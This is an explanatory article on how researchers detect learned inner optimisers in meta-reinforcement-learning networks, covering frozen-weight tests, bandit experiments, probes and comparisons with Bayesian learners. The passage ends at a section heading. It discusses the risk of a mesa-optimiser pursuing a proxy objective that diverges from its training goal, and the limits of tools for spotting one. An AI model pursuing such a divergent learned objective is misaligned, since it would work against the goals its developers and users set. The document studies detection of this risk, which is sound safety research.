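# Finding Learned Inner Optimisers in Neural Networks: Reading Weights versus Watching Activity

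## What an inner optimiser is and the two places to look for it

An inner optimiser is a procedure inside a trained neural network that itself searches or learns towards some objective. It can arise without anyone programming it when engineers train a single network on many related tasks, because a network that works out each new task tends to score better than one that responds to all of them in the same way. The clearest candidates come from reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its choices from reward. Some networks trained this way keep improving at unfamiliar tasks after training has ended, even though their weights, the numbers set by training, no longer change.

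To find out whether a network contains an inner optimiser, researchers can examine its weights, which are the numbers set by training, or the activity those weights produce when the network runs. People arguing about which matters more can easily misunderstand each other, so it helps to use the terms carefully.

### Weights, hidden state and the recurrent update

A neural network consists of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Every connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start random. A training procedure, usually some form of gradient descent, repeatedly measures how far the network's outputs are from the target and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activity of the units changes with each new input.

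In a recurrent network some of that activity carries over from one step to the next. This carried-over activity is the hidden state, and a single equation describes how it moves:

h(t+1) = f(h(t), x(t); W)

Here h(t) is the hidden state at step t, x(t) is the input at that step, W is the set of all weights, and f is the architecture, meaning how the units are connected and what arithmetic each one performs. W has no time index because the weights are the same at every step. Activation dynamics means how h changes from step to step.

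The networks involved can be small. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) used a recurrent layer of 48 units in most of its experiments. The layer was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which uses gates to control what it keeps and discards. By the standard LSTM equations, a layer of that size has roughly ten thousand weights.

Transformers, the design behind today's large language models, can also be described as recurrent networks, even though each token (a word or piece of a word) can draw directly on all the earlier ones. To allow this, every layer computes two lists of numbers for each token: a key, which later tokens use to find it, and a value, which they take from it. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) showed that the stored keys and values act as the hidden state, h in the recurrent equation. At each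 step, the network takes the stored keys and values and the incoming token, adds one more key and value per layer, and produces an output.

*On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (Pakniyat, 2026) gives a proof that the correspondence is exact. In these models, a token's keys and values don't depend on later tokens, so they never change once computed, and the store holds the same keys and values that a fresh pass over the whole text would produce.

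One practical difference is that a recurrent network's hidden state has a fixed size, while a transformer's grows with every token. GPT-2-small, an early and modest language model that Pakniyat uses as his reference case, has 12 layers of width 768 and a context of 1,024 tokens, so it stores nearly 19 million numbers when the context is full. Much of that storage may be unnecessary. When Oren and colleagues deleted stored tokens as the models they tested were running, the models did about as well on two of the four kinds of task with between an eighth and a quarter of the store.

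### The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimiser

The standard account of learned optimisation comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function, which the system explicitly represents. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through possible settings of the weights for ones with low error, and the paper calls it the base optimiser. If the network it produces also runs a search, that network is a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" being, according to the paper, Greek for "below"). The paper warns that the mesa-optimiser is the network itself, running a certain kind of algorithm, and not a small agent inside it.

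Under this definition, whether a system is an optimiser depends on what happens inside it, not on how well it performs. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for anything; its designer did the searching. A network can likewise perform very well by using rules of thumb it learned in training, without searching. So a high score alone can't show whether a network contains an optimiser.

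The distinction matters for safety because the two objectives can diverge. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, so reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the system may competently pursue the red objects instead of the doors.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" also gives a reason to expect mesa-optimisers in networks trained on varied tasks. Suppose the base optimiser has P units of selection effort to divide among N tasks, each of which needs its own policy. If it uses all of that effort to build fixed policies, each task gets P/N units. If it instead uses f(x) units to build an inner search that contributes x units on every task, each task gets (P − f(x))/N + x.

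To illustrate with invented numbers, let P be 1,000 and suppose that building an inner search worth 20 uses 500 of it. With 10 tasks, habits alone give 100 per task and the inner search gives 70. With 100 tasks, habits give 10 and the inner search gives 25. Hubinger and colleagues call the model a toy and concede that many of its simplifications are questionable. One of them, that each task needs a completely separate policy, plainly fails when tasks are related. The calculation gives a reason to look for inner optimisers, but it doesn't estimate how often we would find one.

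They write that it is hard to tell whether a given model is an optimiser, because there is "no general and precise definition of 'optimizer'" and the means of interpreting networks are limited. Better tools alone would not necessarily settle the question, since two investigators could agree about every number in a network and what it does, and still disagree about whether the network is an optimiser.

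Networks that learn are harder to classify. A system that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each option, and favours the better one, improves its choices from experience, but it is much less clear whether it searches a space of plans against an explicitly represented objective. "Inner optimiser", as defined at the opening, is the looser term and covers learning as well as search. An inner RL procedure is an inner optimiser that improves its choices from reward while the weights are fixed.

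Hubinger and colleagues thought the closest existing thing to a mesa-optimiser came from meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), which trains a network by reinforcement on many related tasks so that it learns how to learn each new one. They pointed to 2016 work by Wang and colleagues and to *RL²* (2016), by Duan, Schulman and colleagues. Whether those networks qualify is debatable. *Where Do Human Heuristics Come From?* (2019) observes that one can also describe such a network as following a single policy for a problem in which the current task's identity is hidden.

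### Bandits, value and prediction error

Most of the evidence comes from bandit tasks, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A player chooses among several arms, each of which pays out with an unknown probability, and tries to collect as much as possible in a fixed number of pulls. By pulling an uncertain arm, the player learns more about it but may miss a reward from another arm. The player therefore has to try each arm often enough to judge it, then keep pulling the one that seems best.

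The simplest version that Wang and colleagues used had two arms. Each episode drew new payout probabilities and held them fixed for 100 pulls, and training ran for 20,000 episodes. At each pull, the network received its last action, the reward that followed, and the trial number.

The textbook way to learn such a task is to keep a value V for each arm, an estimate of the reward to expect from it. After a pull the learner compares what it got with what it expected. The difference is the reward prediction error, written δ, and the learner moves V a fraction α of the way towards the new evidence:

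δ = r − V, and then V becomes V + αδ

Suppose an arm has a value of 0.5 and the learning rate, α, is 0.1. If the arm gives a reward of 1, the prediction error is 0.5 and the value rises to 0.55. If the reward is 0, the error is −0.5 and the value falls to 0.45.

Many tasks have more than one step, and the reward arrives only at the end. Temporal-difference (TD) learning handles these by counting predicted future value as part of what the learner received. The error, as *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* sets it out, becomes

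δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts rewards that lie further off. Suppose a light always comes on just before the learner reaches the arm worth 0.55. The light itself pays nothing and has a value of 0 so far. With γ at 0.9, the error on passing from the light to the arm is 0 + 0.9 × 0.55 − 0, or 0.495, and the light's value creeps up to about 0.05. Over many repetitions the value spreads backwards from the reward to whatever reliably comes before it. In a bandit task where each pull stands alone there is no later state to look ahead to, and the formula shrinks back to r − V.

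In an ordinary RL program, a person writes this rule down and the computer stores V in memory. Meta-RL involves two kinds of learning at different speeds. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) uses the example of a racing game where some tracks are more slippery than others. Steering and braking are much the same on every track, so slow changes to the weights over the whole of training can capture them. The driver has to find out how slippery the current track is by driving on it. In an *RL²*-style recurrent network, the weights stay fixed during this faster learning, while the hidden state updates with each new experience and resets when a new task begins.

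### Storage, specification and identification

The value update above fits into a single recurrent unit. Let the unit's activity h stand for the value of one arm, and let the reward be its only input:

h(t+1) = 0.9 × h(t) + 0.1 × r(t)

If h is 0.5 and the reward is 1, the new h is 0.55, as before. A working bandit player would need one such unit per arm, gates that update only the unit for the arm just pulled, and an output stage that usually picks the arm with the higher value. But one unit is enough to separate three questions that people often confuse.

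Where does the network store what it knows about the current task? In the activity. The estimate 0.55 exists only as the present value of h, and setting h back to zero erases it without touching a weight. Wang and colleagues did exactly this at the start of every episode, so whatever their networks had picked up about one pair of arms was gone before the next. (Activity need not be the only quick store. Some designs add "fast weights", which, as *Memory and attention in deep learning* (2021) explains, change more slowly than activity but much faster than ordinary weights.)

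The weights, here 0.9 and 0.1, specify the learning rule. If both were 0.5, each new reward would shift the unit's value five times as much.

A network's weights specify the learned algorithm, which runs in the network's activity. Published descriptions can therefore seem to contradict each other when both are right. Duan and colleagues write that in their method "the algorithm is encoded in the weights". Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, describe the learned algorithm in their model of the brain's prefrontal cortex as "implemented entirely in the prefrontal network's activation dynamics".

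The answers about storage and specification don't settle which kind of access lets an investigator identify the rule. For the single unit, either kind works. An investigator with the weights and the wiring plan can read off the learning rate directly. Without the weights, an investigator can record h and the rewards for a while, fit a linear model that predicts each h from the previous h and the latest reward, and recover the same 0.9 and 0.1.

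Both routes are much harder with 48 gated units and about ten thousand weights. Training doesn't necessarily keep each value in one unit or the learning rate in one weight, and the effective learning rate may change during the task. Even in the one-unit case, the unit follows the prediction-error rule exactly but never holds the prediction error, because the subtraction is already included in the 0.9. An investigator who looked for a prediction-error signal would find none and might wrongly conclude that there was no such rule.

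Task knowledge is held in the network's activity, but the weights specify the learning rule, so inspecting the weights might still reveal that rule. However, a person may not be able to read it there.

In principle, the weights W, the architecture f, a starting state and the sequence of inputs determine every later hidden state through the recurrent equation. This holds even when the network picks its actions partly at random, because each chosen action comes back as an input at the next step. Someone with all this information could therefore compute anything that a recording of the activity contains, but computing it means running the network. A weight-based audit draws its conclusions from the weights without running anything, so it has to find the rule by analysis. The dispute is about how often anyone can do that in practice.

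Recordings have the opposite weakness, because they cover only the inputs somebody tried. If the single unit receives a long run of zero rewards, its activity falls from 0.5 to 0.45 to 0.405 and so on. The unit could be learning that the arm has stopped giving rewards, but the same recording would come from a unit that has no reward input and whose activity decays on its own. Only a run in which the rewards vary can distinguish the two.

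## Freezing the weights to see whether the network still learns

An investigator has to establish that a network still learns after training before asking which learning rule it runs. In the frozen-weight test, the investigator fixes the weights, gives the network a new task, and measures whether it improves. Any improvement has to come from the hidden state, because nothing else in the network changes.

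The test predates the current interest in it. Wang and colleagues list fixed-weight learners going back to 1990 and discuss 2001 work by Hochreiter and co-authors in the most detail. Hochreiter's group trained a recurrent network on a series of related functions. At each step, the network received a value x and the correct y for the previous step, and had to produce the y that matched the current x. After training, it could learn new functions from the same family with its weights held constant.

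Those earlier networks received each right answer one step late. In 2016, *RL²* and a paper by Wang and colleagues instead gave the network its last action and the resulting reward. A reward shows how well a choice turned out, but not whether another choice would have done better, so the network also has to explore.

### Running the test

For a bandit task, the procedure goes as follows.

1. Switch off everything that changes the weights. Wang and colleagues set the training procedure's learning rate to zero. Comparing a copy of the weights from before the test with one from afterwards confirms that nothing moved.
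2. Draw a task the network hasn't met and set the hidden state to its starting value.
3. Let the network play a whole episode, feeding back each action and reward as in training, and record every choice.
4. Repeat this on several hundred new tasks, then average the results separately for the first trial, the second trial and so on.

The evidence of learning is performance that starts near chance and rises within an episode. A high total score is not enough, because a network with a fixed habit can also score well above chance, for example if it prefers the left arm and the left arm usually gives more reward. Its performance would stay flat throughout the episode.

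Three controls help to show where a rise comes from. One is to reset the hidden state halfway through an episode and leave the task alone. If the network was holding what it had learned in its activity, performance should drop to the first-trial level and climb again. If performance doesn't drop, the network is probably getting the answer from somewhere else, such as a cue in its inputs. (Bandit networks often receive the trial number too. The investigator should restart that count, or the network will have a blank memory and an input that normally comes late in an episode.)

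Another control is to scramble the reward input, for example by playing back the rewards from a different episode. The network still gets a realistic mix of wins and losses, but they no longer depend on its choices, so it should stop improving. Wang and colleagues instead removed the reward input, leaving the other inputs in place, and performance fell to chance on all their bandit tasks. For a network that has already finished training, scrambling is a slightly better control, because removing an input might disrupt the network for reasons unrelated to learning.

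Researchers can also push the reward signal in a chosen direction and predict what the network will do. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and six co-authors did this in their 2018 paper, in one of six simulations they designed to match experiments on dopamine and the prefrontal cortex. Their network chose between a safe arm that always gave a reward of 1 and a risky arm that gave 4 with a probability of either 0.125 or 0.5. It had to pull each arm five times, then chose freely for 20 pulls. The part of the network that chose actions received the reward prediction error instead of the reward.

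The researchers subtracted 4 from that signal whenever the risky arm gave a reward, and the network chose the risky arm less often. When they added 1 each time the risky arm gave no reward, the network chose it more often. The weights were frozen, so the altered signal could only have changed these choices through the network's activity.

The remaining control is to test the network on held-out tasks, which the investigator kept out of training. Otherwise, the network might recognise a task from training and recall what to do. Wang and Kurth-Nelson's most demanding version copied a 1940s experiment in which the psychologist Harry Harlow gave monkeys pairs of unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. The network saw two pictures on a simulated screen and had to turn towards one. Choosing one picture earned 1 point, and choosing the other lost 1 point. The pair stayed the same for up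 to six trials, while the pictures swapped sides at random. The network trained on 1,000 photographs and was tested on a separate 1,000.

The successful networks chose at chance on the first trial and almost perfectly from the second. They can't have stored the answers in their weights, because the pictures were new and the choice of rewarded picture was arbitrary. But the weights could store the general rule that one of the two pictures always gives a reward.

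Only 14 of the 50 networks reached that level. The task also required them to process photographs and keep facing the screen, and they spent much of their early training learning those skills. Even so, a suitable architecture and set of tasks did not reliably produce a one-trial learner. A network that fails the test may not have trained well enough, so investigators shouldn't assume that every network with a memory and varied training tasks contains an inner RL procedure.

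### The two-armed bandit

The main demonstration in the 2018 paper reuses the two-armed bandit from 2016. After training, Wang and Kurth-Nelson froze the weights and ran 300 test episodes of 100 trials. The network tried both arms and gradually settled on the better one. It settled sooner when the arms' reward probabilities were 0.25 and 0.75 than when they were 0.6 and 0.4. A sensible learner would do the same, because closer probabilities take longer to tell apart.

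The usual measure of success is cumulative regret, the expected reward that a player gives up by pulling the worse arm. Let p* be the better arm's payout probability and p(t) that of the arm pulled on trial t. Over T trials, the regret is

R = (p* − p(1)) + (p* − p(2)) + … + (p* − p(T))

With arms whose expected rewards are 0.25 and 0.75, each wrong pull adds 0.5 to the regret. Choosing at random for 100 trials leads to about 50 wrong pulls and a regret of about 25.

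Both papers compared their networks with three standard methods. Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods add a bonus to the estimated value of arms that the player has tried less. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payout for each arm from the player's current beliefs and picks the arm with the highest draw. Gittins indices score each arm by its likely payout and the value of learning more about it. Wang and colleagues treat them as optimal for this problem. In their 2016 experiment, the network had less regret than UCB and Thompson sampling but more than Gittins.

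That comparison slightly favours the network, because Wang and colleagues trained with 100 randomly chosen combinations of settings and reported the average of the best five. They picked the five using half of the test episodes and scored them on the other half, so the result isn't just lucky selection. It shows what this kind of training can produce, but a typical run may do worse.

In one version of the training tasks, the two arms' payout probabilities always added up to 1, so a win on the left arm was also evidence against the right arm. A network trained on these correlated arms found the better arm faster than one trained on independent arms, even though both were tested on the same problem, with payout probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75.

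Suppose a player has won 6 times in 8 pulls of the left arm and has never pulled the right. If the arms are independent, the right arm's estimated payout probability is still 0.50. If the two probabilities add up to 1 and the left arm's estimate is 0.70, the right arm's estimate is 0.30. Standard UCB and Thompson sampling can't use this link between the arms. The network had learned that the arms were linked in this family of tasks, and the way it learned within each task made use of that link.

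The same thing happened in a task with two cues, where one led to reward, the other didn't, and the roles switched from time to time. After the outcome for one cue changed, the network's prediction for the other changed too, before it had any new data on that cue. A rule that updates only the value of the option just tried would have left the second prediction unchanged.

Wang and Kurth-Nelson also looked at the hidden state during the bandit task. It consists of 48 numbers, too many to plot directly, so they used principal component analysis to plot the activity along the two directions in which it varied most. As rewards came in over an episode, the activity moved along a fairly consistent path towards one of two ends, one for each arm. When the two arms were hard to tell apart, it sometimes moved towards one end and turned back after later rewards contradicted the early ones.

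After training on correlated arms, the final states plotted for different payout probabilities lay along a single curve, which makes sense because one number is enough to describe such a task. The pattern was more complicated after training on independent arms, which take two numbers to describe. The plots fit well with the idea that the activity holds a running estimate of the payouts, but they don't show how the network computes it. Any network that ends up choosing one arm more often will also have different activity depending on which arm that is.

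### Unit activity and the inner learning rate

If the network learns from reward, its hidden state should carry the quantities such learning needs. To look for them, Wang and Kurth-Nelson used a task in which an arm becomes more likely to pay the longer the player leaves it alone. If an arm has a baseline probability p₀ and n trials have passed since the player last chose it, it pays with probability

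1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁺¹

The reward probability of an arm with a baseline of 0.2 therefore rises to 0.36 after one trial in which it isn't chosen, and to about 0.49 after two. A good player mostly pulls the arm with the higher baseline but occasionally returns to the other. The network learned to divide its choices roughly in proportion to the reward each arm had given, much as monkeys do. It also did this with baseline probabilities between 0.1 and 0.2 and between 0.3 and 0.4, which the researchers had left out of training. This is a fairly mild test of generalisation, because the network had trained on values on either side of each gap.

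The researchers found that activity among the 48 units correlated with the last action, the last reward, the combination of the two, and the current value of the left arm. It correlated even more strongly with the upcoming action.

The last action and the last reward are inputs to the network, so we would expect to find them in its activity. Finding the value of an arm is more informative, because no input carries it and the network must have computed it from its history. However, training also required the network to output an estimate of future reward alongside its choices, which directly encouraged it to represent something like value. The values of the two arms were also so negatively correlated (−0.95) that the researchers analysed only one of them. The unit recordings support the claim that the network tracks value, but they do not show what rule updates that value.

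The volatile bandit task shows in more detail how the network updates. Each test episode had 200 trials. In one half, the payout probabilities stayed fixed, and in the other half, the better and worse arms swapped every 25 trials. A good learner should rely more on recent rewards when the arms keep swapping, because older rewards soon go out of date. People do this, and the network also did it with its weights frozen.

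To measure the effect, Wang and Kurth-Nelson fitted the textbook prediction-error rule to the choices from all the test episodes, ten trials at a time, to find the learning rate α that best explained them. The same method recovered the correct α from an artificial player whose α was known and constant. The network's fitted rate was higher in the volatile half than in the stable half. It was also orders of magnitude larger than the training procedure's learning rate of 0.00005. A modest inner rate of 0.1, for example, would be 2,000 times as large.

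That ratio is limited evidence of a separate learning process because the two rates aren't in the same units. The training rate scales changes to weights, while α scales changes to a value estimate. The fitted α also describes the network's choices in terms of a prediction-error rule chosen by the investigator, who could fit a learning rate to many kinds of player, including some that don't use that rule. The change in the fitted rate within an episode is stronger evidence, because the weights were frozen at the time.

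The activity of about 37% of the units, or roughly 18 of the 48, tracked whether the current period was volatile. The signal appeared soon after trial 25, when the first swap happens in an episode that starts with the volatile half. The researchers then took the two units that tracked volatility most closely and lowered their activity by a fixed amount from the start of the volatile period. The network's measured learning rate fell, so at least two of the units helped to set how fast the network learned, as well as tracking volatility.

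### The dispute over what the result means

In 2020, AI safety researchers argued over whether these findings amounted to mesa-optimisation. Adam Scholl wrote up an interview with Matthew Botvinick, the 2018 paper's senior author, who recalled that his group had not set out to build a system that learns to learn. Scholl considered the result a relatively clear example of mesa-optimisation. He also took it as tentative evidence that training tends to produce inner optimisers whether or not anyone wants them.

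Rohin Shah objected that this was basic reinforcement learning theory. In a bandit task, the player can't see which arm is better, so any good policy has to depend on the history of actions and rewards, and successful training will find a good policy. The trained network will therefore explore first and then favour the arm that has produced rewards, and anyone who already knew this shouldn't change their mind when they see it happen. Shah agreed that the network had learned a learning algorithm and that the learning took place in its activity, but he disputed how much anyone should conclude from that.

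*Where Do Human Heuristics Come From?* observes that a network that still learns with its weights frozen can be described as either a learning algorithm or a policy for a problem with hidden information. Passing the frozen-weight test is therefore not evidence for one description over the other.

Evan Hubinger, the lead author of "Risks from Learned Optimization", agreed with Shah that the result was not new evidence for mesa-optimisation, and added that it gave no information about the models' internal structure. In that paper, he and his co-authors had named meta-RL as the closest existing candidate but declined to say whether any current system qualified.

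Hubinger's remark is too strong if taken literally, because the 2018 paper does report on the inside of its networks, including the effect of suppressing two units. But he is right about the question he cared about, since none of the bandit recordings show the network generating options and scoring them against an objective.

Another participant suggested that the network might be following a very crude rule, such as usually picking whichever arm had paid best over the last ten steps and otherwise picking at random. Others replied that such a rule would need only a very simple mechanism, whereas the recorded activity varied in richer ways. They thought these networks learn to approximate Bayesian inference, holding a belief about each arm's payout and revising it by the laws of probability. They cited theoretical work, including that of Ortega and co-authors from 2019. *Meta-learned models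 of cognition* cites the same work for the result that meta-learning can construct Bayes-optimal learning algorithms.

This reply makes it less likely that the networks rely on a crude habit, but it doesn't really answer Shah or Hubinger. Shah would expect successful training to approach the Bayes-optimal policy, and a network can do Bayesian inference on a bandit by counting wins and losses, without any search. The bandit networks are inner optimisers under the looser definition, which includes learning, but the results don't settle whether they meet the 2019 definition, which requires search. Much of the disagreement came from people using these two definitions without saying which they meant.

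This criticism only partly answers Scholl's broader worry. If good policies learn within an episode when a task has hidden information, we should expect capable systems to do a lot of it. Another participant distinguished working out which of several familiar situations one is in from acquiring a new ability. The bandit networks are clearly working out which situation they are in. A system that acquired a new ability after its developers had measured what it could do would be more worrying, and these experiments give little evidence about that.

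### Separating rival rules by their choices

A network that passes the frozen-weight test with all its controls has learned without changing its weights. The test doesn't show what procedure the network used to learn or whether that procedure involves search. An investigator can narrow down the procedure by finding a history after which rival learning rules would make different choices, then checking which choice the network makes.

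Suppose a network has pulled one arm eight times and won six, has never tried the other arm, and then loses on the ninth pull. Win-stay-lose-shift is a simple rule that repeats an action after a reward and switches after a loss. Its choice depends only on the last result, so here it switches to the other arm.

A Bayesian player who starts with a uniform prior, treating every payout probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, estimates an arm's payout after w wins in n pulls as

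(w + 1) / (n + 2)

After six wins in eight pulls, the Bayesian estimate of the familiar arm's chance of winning is 7/10, or 0.70. A loss on the ninth pull lowers it to 7/11, or about 0.64. The estimate for the untried arm is 1/2, so the comparison still favours staying with the familiar arm.

The prediction-error rule is harder to tell apart from the Bayesian one because it also builds up an estimate over many pulls. But it gives more weight to recent results, so its estimate depends on the order of wins and losses, while the Bayesian estimate depends only on the totals. The table compares the rules on two histories, with the prediction-error rule starting at 0.50 and using a learning rate of 0.1.

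| Rule | Two losses, six wins, then a loss | Six wins, then four losses |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | Switches | Switches |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.64, stays | 0.58, stays |
| Prediction error, α = 0.1 | 0.62, stays | 0.48, switches |

In the left-hand history, the Bayesian and prediction-error rules predict the same choice, so the network's choice can only distinguish win-stay-lose-shift from those two. In the right-hand history, the Bayesian rule predicts a different choice from the other two rules.

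An investigator can create these histories by forcing the pulls and supplying the rewards. The networks choose partly at random, so a single switch is weak evidence, and it is better to read the probability the network gives to each arm. The best choice also depends on how many pulls are left. With many left, even an ideal Bayesian player might try the unknown arm, because it could turn out to be better and there would be time to benefit. On the last pull of an episode, exploring has no later benefit, so the player should take the arm with the higher estimate.

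The published results are already evidence against plain win-stay-lose-shift. When the arms have reward probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, a player using that rule leaves the good arm after a quarter of its pulls and the bad arm after three quarters. In the long run it pulls the bad arm on a quarter of trials, for a regret of about 12.5 over 100 trials. Wang and Kurth-Nelson tested their network on the same pair of arms and plotted its regret on a scale that runs only to 4.

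Another task in the 2018 paper shows that a network's choices are less helpful for deciding whether it searches. In the two-step task, each of two actions usually leads to its own second stage, but one time in five it leads to the other action's stage. One second stage gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and these probabilities occasionally swap. Suppose a player takes action A, makes the rare transition to the stage that usually follows action B, and gets a reward. A model-free learner, which strengthens whatever it did before a reward, repeats A. A model-based learner, which uses knowledge of where actions lead, switches to B.

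With its weights frozen, Wang and Kurth-Nelson's network behaved like a model-based learner, even though they had trained it with a model-free algorithm. Its prediction errors closely matched those of a model-based planner (r² = 0.89) and were unrelated to anything unique to the model-free account. Scholl thought this sounded like a description of search.

But a network could make the same choices without looking ahead. It could infer from recent rewards which second stage is currently the good one, and keep a separate learned habit for each case. Both accounts fitted the network's choices about equally well, and the researchers accepted that the two-step task couldn't rule out the simpler one.

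They therefore designed a harder task. The network had to move through a map of 32 locations. The connections between locations never changed, but the rewards were rearranged in every episode and shown to the network at the start. There were more than a billion possible arrangements, far more than the network could have seen in training. It had five steps to process the information before making five moves. On arrangements it hadn't seen, it performed close to the optimum and beat a strategy of heading straight for the largest reward. During the five processing steps, its prediction of the reward it would collect became steadily more accurate.

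Something in the network's activity was improving the answer before the network made a move, which is a better reason to suspect search than anything in the bandit results. The network might have been comparing possible routes or refining its estimates without ever representing a whole route, and its choices could look the same either way.

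## Identifying the learning rule from hidden states

The network that solved the 32-location maps improved its answer before it made a move, so an investigator couldn't tell how from its choices alone. With recordings of the hidden state, the investigator can find which quantities the activity encodes, measure how each reward changes them, and then alter them to see whether the network's behaviour changes as the suspected rule predicts. All three steps are needed because a quantity can appear in the activity by coincidence, or be encoded there without affecting what the network does.

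### Probes and slowly drifting signals

A probe is a simple model trained to read a chosen variable out of a network's hidden states. A linear probe multiplies each unit's activity by a number and adds up the results:

v̂ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The investigator fits the probe's parameters, w and b, to the variable on some episodes, then tests the probe on others. For a bandit network, the obvious candidates for the variable are the value of each arm, the latest reward prediction error, and uncertainty, which a Bayesian learner could track by counting how often it has pulled each arm. The investigator calculates these from the history of actions and rewards, using the learning rule being tested.

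A good score on this test can be a coincidence. A value that moves a tenth of the way towards each new reward changes slowly, but so do many other signals in a network, such as a unit that tracks how much of the episode has passed. Two unrelated slow signals will often rise or fall together for a while, because each makes only a few independent movements during a recording.

A standard approximation shows how serious this is. Suppose two unrelated signals keep fractions a and b of their previous levels from one trial to the next. A recording of n trials then contains only as much evidence about whether they are correlated as

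n(1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

independent trials. With 200 trials and both fractions at 0.9, that comes to about 21. A significance test that assumes 200 independent trials will accept any correlation stronger than about 0.14. With only 21 effective trials, roughly half of all unrelated pairs would pass, instead of the intended one in twenty.

Neuroscientists ran into this problem with recordings from the striatum, a brain region involved in learning from reward. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, argued that the published evidence for neurons that represent the values of actions had at least one of two flaws. Even weak correlations over time could make a neuron seem to represent value, and the experiments designed to separate value from other decision variables couldn't do so.

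*Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, a later paper that addresses this criticism, agrees that a link between neural activity and value is hard to prove when both change slowly. It describes how Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein checked for this problem by comparing each neuron's activity with behaviour from other sessions, where any match must be a coincidence.

The same check works on an artificial network. The investigator pairs the hidden states from one episode with the values from another, fits the probe again, and repeats this several hundred times. The resulting scores show how well the probe can do from slow drift alone, and the correctly paired data have to score higher. The check also controls for trends that all episodes share, such as values that tend to rise as the network settles on the better arm.

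A probe for the left arm's value may be decoding the network's preference instead, because a network that values the left arm more also chooses it more often. To separate the two, the investigator can force the pulls and set the rewards so that both arms give high rewards in some episodes and low rewards in others. Both values then change a lot while the preference stays roughly even, so the activity of a unit that tracks only preference won't vary with them.

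### Comparing a network with an ideal learner

A probe can also do well on a network that has learned nothing. In a recurrent network with random weights, different histories tend to produce different hidden states, so the activity holds a jumbled record of past inputs. A flexible enough probe can calculate the value from that record by itself. Investigators should therefore fit the same probe to an untrained copy of the network and measure how much training improves the probe's accuracy.

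Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) faced this problem in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* when they tested whether meta-trained networks carry out the same computation as an ideal Bayesian learner. They used 14 tasks with known best solutions: ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits. Each episode lasted 20 steps. They trained ten networks on each task, with an LSTM layer of 32 units for prediction and 256 for bandits.

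An LSTM has a memory cell alongside each unit's output, so the full state came to 64 or 512 numbers. On a two-armed bandit with win-or-lose rewards, the ideal learner needs to track only four numbers, the counts of wins and losses on each arm.

The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal learner. To compare how the two worked inside, Mikulik and colleagues adapted a test from theoretical computer science called simulation. One system simulates another if there is a consistent way to translate the second system's states into states of the first. When both receive the same inputs, the translated states must follow the right sequence and produce the right outputs.

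The researchers gave the same histories to the network and the ideal learner, then trained small networks to translate each one's states into the other's. On 500 new episodes, they measured how far each translated state was from the real one. They also put the translated state into the receiving system and checked whether that system produced the right output, which an ordinary probe doesn't test.

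Translating the network's states into the ideal learner's worked well on both measures, but translating in the opposite direction sometimes gave wrong outputs. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the networks keep more information than they need. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same totals, so they put the ideal learner in the same state. Training doesn't directly reward the network for discarding the order, so it may end up in a different state after each sequence, and no translation can turn the ideal learner's single state into both.

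For the bandit tasks, the distance between translated and real states was already small before training, so a small distance alone is little evidence of what the network has learned. Plots of activity in a few dimensions have the same problem. On one of the win-or-lose bandits, the first few principal components explained 96% of the variation in the networks' activity after training and 97% before, so a tidy plot is evidence of a learned procedure only if the untrained network's plot looks different.

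*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation Under Partial Observability* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a different kind of training would remove the surplus information. The networks had 256 recurrent units followed by a bottleneck, a narrow layer of 4 to 16 units. Some networks learned everything from reward, in the style of *RL²*. In the others, the recurrent units and the bottleneck learned to predict the next observation and reward, and a separate part learned from reward how to act on the bottleneck's activity. The researchers tested both designs on six kinds of task, with at least five training runs for each.

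On a two-armed bandit, the networks trained only on reward and the predictive networks both earned close to the ideal return. But when Kuo and colleagues mapped the ideal Bayesian learner's states to those in the bottleneck, the mean squared error was 0.054 for the reward-only networks and 0.008 for the predictive ones. In the recurrent layer, the reward-only networks had the smaller error, 0.114 compared with 0.214. Someone who recorded only the recurrent layer would have concluded that predictive training made the network less like a Bayesian learner.

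The designs also behaved differently on a harder task with eleven arms and six pulls. One of the first ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave a tenth of the good arm's number, so a reward of 0.3 meant arm 3 was the good one. The best plan is to pull the eleventh arm once and then the good arm five times. Only the predictive networks learned to do this. The others learned to pull the eleventh arm first but didn't consistently use the information from it. Their translation error in the bottleneck was 0.51, compared with 0.02 for the predictive networks.

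The two-armed bandit result matters more for someone examining a network. An ordinary meta-RL network can get nearly the best possible return without storing its beliefs in a tidy form, so failing to find a neat value signal is weak evidence that the network doesn't learn. Developers who want a network that is easier to examine could add predictive training, which took about 30–40% longer in these experiments, but this doesn't help with a network someone else has already trained. Both studies also relied on tasks whose ideal solution the researchers could calculate, which is rarely possible for the tasks large systems do.

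### Fixed points and the effect of one reward

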